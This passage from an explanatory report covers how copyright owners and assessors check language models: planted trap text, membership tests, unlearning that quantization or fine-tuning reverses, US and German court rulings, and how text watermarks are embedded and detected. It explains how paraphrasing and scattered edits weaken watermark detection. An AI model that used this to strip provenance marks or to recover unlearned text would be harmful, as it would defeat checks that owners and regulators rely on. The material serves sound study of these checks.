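A shorter minimum match length catches more copies but also blocks more harmless text. With a five-word minimum, the 0.9% overlap between unrelated books means that the filter would block phrases totaling about 720 words in an 80,000-word novel. A longer minimum can still block harmless quotations, because an index of a whole copyrighted book includes any Bible verses and political speeches the book quotes, along with its standard copyright notice. The developer has to remove such passages from the index or allow them separately. The filter also cannot detect whether a user has a license or is quoting two sentences in a review.

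### Marking, checking and unlearning

Each part of the agreement that Dong and colleagues proposed, from excluding marked texts to unlearning them on request, runs into difficulties.

Exclusion works only if every copy carries the mark. Of the 81 books that Liu and colleagues tested, 80 appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. Pirates can strip out a visible notice, and reviews and fan sites quote passages without the notice. Owners also cannot mark copies already in circulation.

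**Planted text** could help an owner find out whether a developer ignored the mark. The owner inserts an invented sequence that appears nowhere else, then tests whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* while training a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. With 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, their test ranked a planted sequence above an unplanted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few authors would want to repeat a meaningless sequence 1,000 times in a novel, and a developer who removes repeated passages might delete it.

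**Membership tests** try to determine whether ordinary text was in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the existing tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Cooper and colleagues propose a more cautious test. The assessor calculates how probable the model finds the disputed passage, does the same for N comparable passages that it cannot have seen, and computes:

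p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A passage from outside the training data would get a p-value this low at most 0.5% of the time, provided the comparison passages are similar to it. An owner who tests 1,000 passages at this level should expect about five false alarms if the developer used none of them.

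A high p does not show that the work was absent from the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 reproduced less than 1% of the 50-token passages known to be in its training data. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. A developer could check much more reliably by searching its own training data, but the copyright owner would have to trust the search or have someone audit it.

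**Unlearning** is the hardest part to verify, because a model can stop producing a text while still retaining it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods designed to remove material while preserving the model's general ability. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Storing their weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, raised that figure to 83%.

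Results for Llama 3.1 405B support the same conclusion, although they concern ordinary chatbot training. Liu and colleagues found that coverage on their five-word measure fell from as much as 92% in the original model to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels brought it back to between 50% and 80% on books by other authors. The exact percentages are open to Cooper's objections, but the recovery is too large to ignore. An assessor should therefore test an unlearned model again after compression and further fine-tuning. Retraining without the text is the surest remedy, but it is very expensive for a large model.

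### What courts have decided

Copyright cases about language models raise three separate issues: whether the developer could lawfully train on a work, whether the model contains a copy of it, and whether an output infringes.

In June 2025, two US district courts ruled for AI developers on training, with limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but let the claim over Anthropic's library of pirated copies proceed. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement received approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also found fair use but wrote that proof of harm to the market for the authors' books could change the result. Both decisions depended on the evidence in the case, as EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use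 Rulings to Case Records*. Neither group of authors had shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

On 29 September 2026, however, the first US appeals court to rule on the issue, the Third Circuit, rejected a fair use defense by Ross Intelligence. The defunct company had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a search tool. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to extend to chatbot developers. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the general question remained unsettled in the US as of 5 November 2026.

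German courts have gone further on memorized copies. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich case about song lyrics, the court held that both the memorized copy in the model and the outputs infringed copyright. An appeal was pending in January 2026. On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, in the model, in offering the model to the public and in the outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores a recording imperfectly but is still a copy. It applied US fair use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and still found infringement.

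Whether a model itself contains an infringing copy matters because, as Cooper and colleagues note, US courts can order the destruction of such copies, which could include the model. Output filters would not remove a copy from the weights, but they may strengthen a fair use defense. The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that the amount a developer copied weighs less heavily against the developer where safeguards prevent infringing output.

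A long text match is good evidence that a model memorized a passage, but a court still has to decide who owns the passage, whether the user or developer had permission, and whether an exception such as fair use applies. How someone obtained the text may matter too. A copy that appears after a simple request is stronger evidence of a threat to book sales than one that costs $120 and requires defeating safeguards.

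An output that matches no protected text may still infringe copyright. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, near-verbatim recall was zero. But the model wrote a scene with George R. R. Martin's characters and much of his plot, which a court could find substantially similar to the book.

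## Marking generated text and checking for the mark

When a model writes something new, an assessor has no original to compare it with. The developer can instead watermark the text by changing how the model picks each token. A detector can often find the watermark in a few hundred words of prose, but it is less reliable on short or edited text.

### How a green-list watermark works

The randomized "green" tokens that Dong and colleagues describe in their survey come from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). The software takes four steps for each token:

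1. **Hash the preceding text.** The software puts the previous token, or several of them, through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. A secret key stops outsiders from calculating the same number.
2. **Choose the green list.** The number determines which tokens are green. They make up a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, for example a quarter.
3. **Raise the green scores.** A model gives every token a score, which the software converts into a probability. The software first adds a constant δ to the score of each green token. This δ has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.
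4. **Sample.** The software picks a token in the usual way, then starts again with a new list.

With δ = 2, a green token's probability increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to a red token's. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The list makes little difference where only one word fits. A red token with a probability of 99.9% would fall no lower than about 99.3%.

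The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the list at each position, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the average for a writer who doesn't know the lists. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, such a writer would use about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If the text has 90, z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. If a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable, the threshold can be about 2.3.

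At the stricter threshold and with half the vocabulary on each list, the detector found the mark in 98.4% of 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta.

Repetition can cause false positives that the formula does not account for. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times will contain thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

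### What editing does to the count

Suppose someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random. A position keeps its signal only if its own token and all the tokens that determined its list are unchanged. If each list depends on one earlier token, 0.75², or 56%, of positions keep their signal. If it depends on four, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, do. We can assume that the disrupted positions are green with probability γ, as in unmarked text, because the detector's list there is now unrelated to the token.

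| Change to the 200-token text | Earlier tokens used for each list | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 90 | 6.5 |
| 50 tokens replaced at random | One | 72.5 | 3.7 |
| 50 tokens replaced at random | Four | 59.5 | 1.55 |
| One block of 50 tokens replaced | Four | 79.2 | 4.8 |

The last row shows that the position of the edits matters as much as their number. Replacing one block disrupts only that block and the four positions after it, so rewriting one paragraph does less damage than changing a word in every line.

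A longer context makes the mark more fragile, but it also keeps the rule secret. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), the same group explains that outsiders who study enough marked text can learn the lists if each depends on a single token. Longer phrases also recur less often, so repetition causes fewer false positives. As a compromise, one of the group's designs uses a context of four tokens but seeds the list with only one of them, chosen by a fixed rule. Many edits to the other three then leave the list unchanged.

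### Changing only the source of randomness

A green list changes the model's probabilities, so it can make the model choose a slightly worse word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, does not change them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the version the company uses for its own models.

Suppose again that "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%. Ordinary software chooses between them with a random number, while watermarking software calculates the number from the key and the preceding few words. Across many sentences the model still writes each word about half the time, and a reader without the key cannot see a difference. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

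*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, illustrates the principle with coin flips. A fair coin would match a keyed sequence of 12 flips about once in 4,000 attempts. A real detector also looks for more matches with the key than chance would produce, but it has to handle thousands of possible tokens with unequal probabilities.

There is good evidence that the watermark doesn't reduce quality. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind watermarked a portion of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference either.

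Watermarking can still make a model's answers to a repeated prompt more alike, because the same key and the same preceding words always give the same number. Mistral reduces this effect by keeping several sets of keys and choosing one at random for each request.

### Text with little room for a mark

Both kinds of watermark depend on the model having a choice of words. In the green-list example, 45% of the tokens were green, so z reaches 4 after 75 tokens. If the subject leaves the model less choice and the share drops to 30%, the detector needs 1,200 tokens to reach the same z.

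In Anthropic's example, the word after "Newton's *Principia*" has to be "Mathematica". Sums and most computer code are similarly constrained, although comments in the code leave more freedom.

Proofreading also leaves Claude few choices. If a user asks it to correct only grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for a detector to find it. A translation carries a full mark because Claude picks every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could acquire an AI signature when Claude cleans it up or translates it. This concern is much greater for translations and heavy rewrites than for spelling checks.

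Memorized text is a harder case for the survey's claim that watermarks can help protect copyright, because a model reciting a passage has almost no choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when their detector missed a marked text, the model had typically repeated memorized human writing exactly or closely. A watermark is therefore likely to be faintest in a long verbatim copy of a novel, which is the output the copyright owner would most want to trace.

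### How well marks survive in use

Early tests of whether watermarks survive editing were fairly encouraging. In their second 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked volunteers to rewrite marked text to remove the watermark. The detector needed 800 tokens on average to find it, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. When GPT-3.5 or a specialized paraphrasing model did the rewriting, the detector ranked a marked 200-token text above an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. That is well above chance, but too unreliable for judging a single short essay. Most of these experiments also used lists that depend on a single token, the easiest design for outsiders to learn.

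The group also tested marked passages inside longer human-written documents, where the surrounding text weakens the signal. If 150 marked tokens with a green share of 45% sit in a 600-token document, z is 2.8 for the whole document but 5.7 for the passage alone. A detector can search for the stretch with the highest score, but it then needs a stricter threshold because it makes many comparisons.

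Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's more recent tests of textGrain, the watermark the company announced on 5 October. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

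A drop of this size is unsurprising given the green-list arithmetic. With four-token contexts and a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would flag the edited example in the table just over 20% of the time.

Better detectors can improve results for unedited text. Mistral reports that its system detected 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a higher share than SynthID-Text or textGrain. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company's tests favor its own product, so an independent comparison would be more useful to a buyer.

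Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark while preserving the text's quality, even if the key and the detector are secret. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still a good answer, and can make small changes that often preserve quality and, in sufficient number, can lead to a wide range of other good answers. The theorem does not imply that casual editing will remove a watermark, or that removal will take little effort.

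Some researchers have tried marking meaning instead of individual tokens. In *SemStamp* (2023), Hou, Zhang and colleagues have the model write candidate sentences until the meaning of one falls within a range the watermark allows. A paraphrase usually stays close to the original meaning, so the mark is more likely to survive. The method needs more computation because the model may discard several versions of each sentence.

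A company could also store everything its model writes and search the archive for a match. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that this can work even after strong paraphrasing, but in their tests it did worse than watermarking on longer edited texts. The archive would also contain the model's replies to every user, including any personal data in them.

### From error rates to a judgement

A teacher or editor who receives a positive result wants to know how likely the text is to carry the mark. That depends on the detector's accuracy and on the share of checked texts that are marked.

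This example assumes 10,000 short texts, of which 1,000 are marked, and a detector with textGrain's results for 200-token passages on psychology. It also assumes that editing reduces the detection rate for these texts to 17%.

| | Unedited | After edits |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts flagged | 800 | 170 |
| Unmarked texts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Flags that are correct | 90% | 65% |
| Marked texts missed | 200 | 830 |

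Editing does not change the number of false flags, because they come from the 9,000 unmarked texts. After the edits, about one flag in three is wrong, and a negative result is nearly useless. An unflagged text still has an 8.5% chance of being marked, compared with 10% before the test.

If only 100 of the 10,000 texts are marked and none have been edited, the detector flags 80 marked texts and 99 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong. A school where few students use the model could therefore accuse more innocent students than guilty ones if it treated a flag as proof.

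A stricter threshold reduces false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 9,000 unmarked texts would produce about 9 false flags instead of 90. But the detector would also miss more marked texts, so the right threshold depends on the use. A researcher who wants to estimate how much of a website came from a model can correct for a known error rate. A disciplinary panel needs a very low false-positive rate and other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student.

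### Who marks text and who can check it

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output machine-identifiable as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies meet this requirement. It is voluntary, and companies can comply by other means.

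United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the code's glossary excludes text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many chatbot replies, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that. Even at 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector missed about one in five psychology passages.

Companies have taken different approaches to the law:

- **Anthropic** marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists its current models and many older ones as supported, though some of the older models do not carry the mark reliably under every setting.
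- **OpenAI** began with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for some models. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a US law firm, writes that the company shelved an earlier plan in 2024 after its research found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use a watermarked product less.
- **Google** was marking Gemini's text before the law took effect and has released its method as open source. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that SynthID now covers most of the text Google's AI generates.

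The software that samples tokens adds the watermark. People who download a model's weights and run it themselves choose that software, so their output may not be watermarked even if the developer watermarks its own service.

Few people can check for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Most people therefore cannot test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Rijo reports that OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organizations case by case, and keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of errors.

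Each company's key works only for its own watermark, so a publisher who wants to check a manuscript needs access to several detectors. Even if all of them return negative results, a model that doesn't watermark its output could have written the text. Positive results can't be independently checked because, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* observes, only the company with the secret key can run the test.

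### What a match can establish

A match is evidence that a particular company's model processed the text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A scientist who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will get a fully marked English version, although the research and argument are her own. Someone may also have changed the text after the model produced it. People can forge watermarks, so even a very high score does not prove that the model was involved.

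A match also does not show who owns the text, because ownership depends on copyright law, contracts and what each person contributed, none of which the detector examines. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, adds that OpenAI's detector cannot determine whether the information in a text is accurate.

Whether a watermark identifies the user depends on how the developer designs it. Anthropic says that neither its mark nor its key contains anything about the user, their organization or their chats. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the company's mark. A developer could instead give each customer a separate key, and a match would then link the text to an account. Users cannot inspect the keys, so they must rely on the company's description or on an auditor with access to the system.
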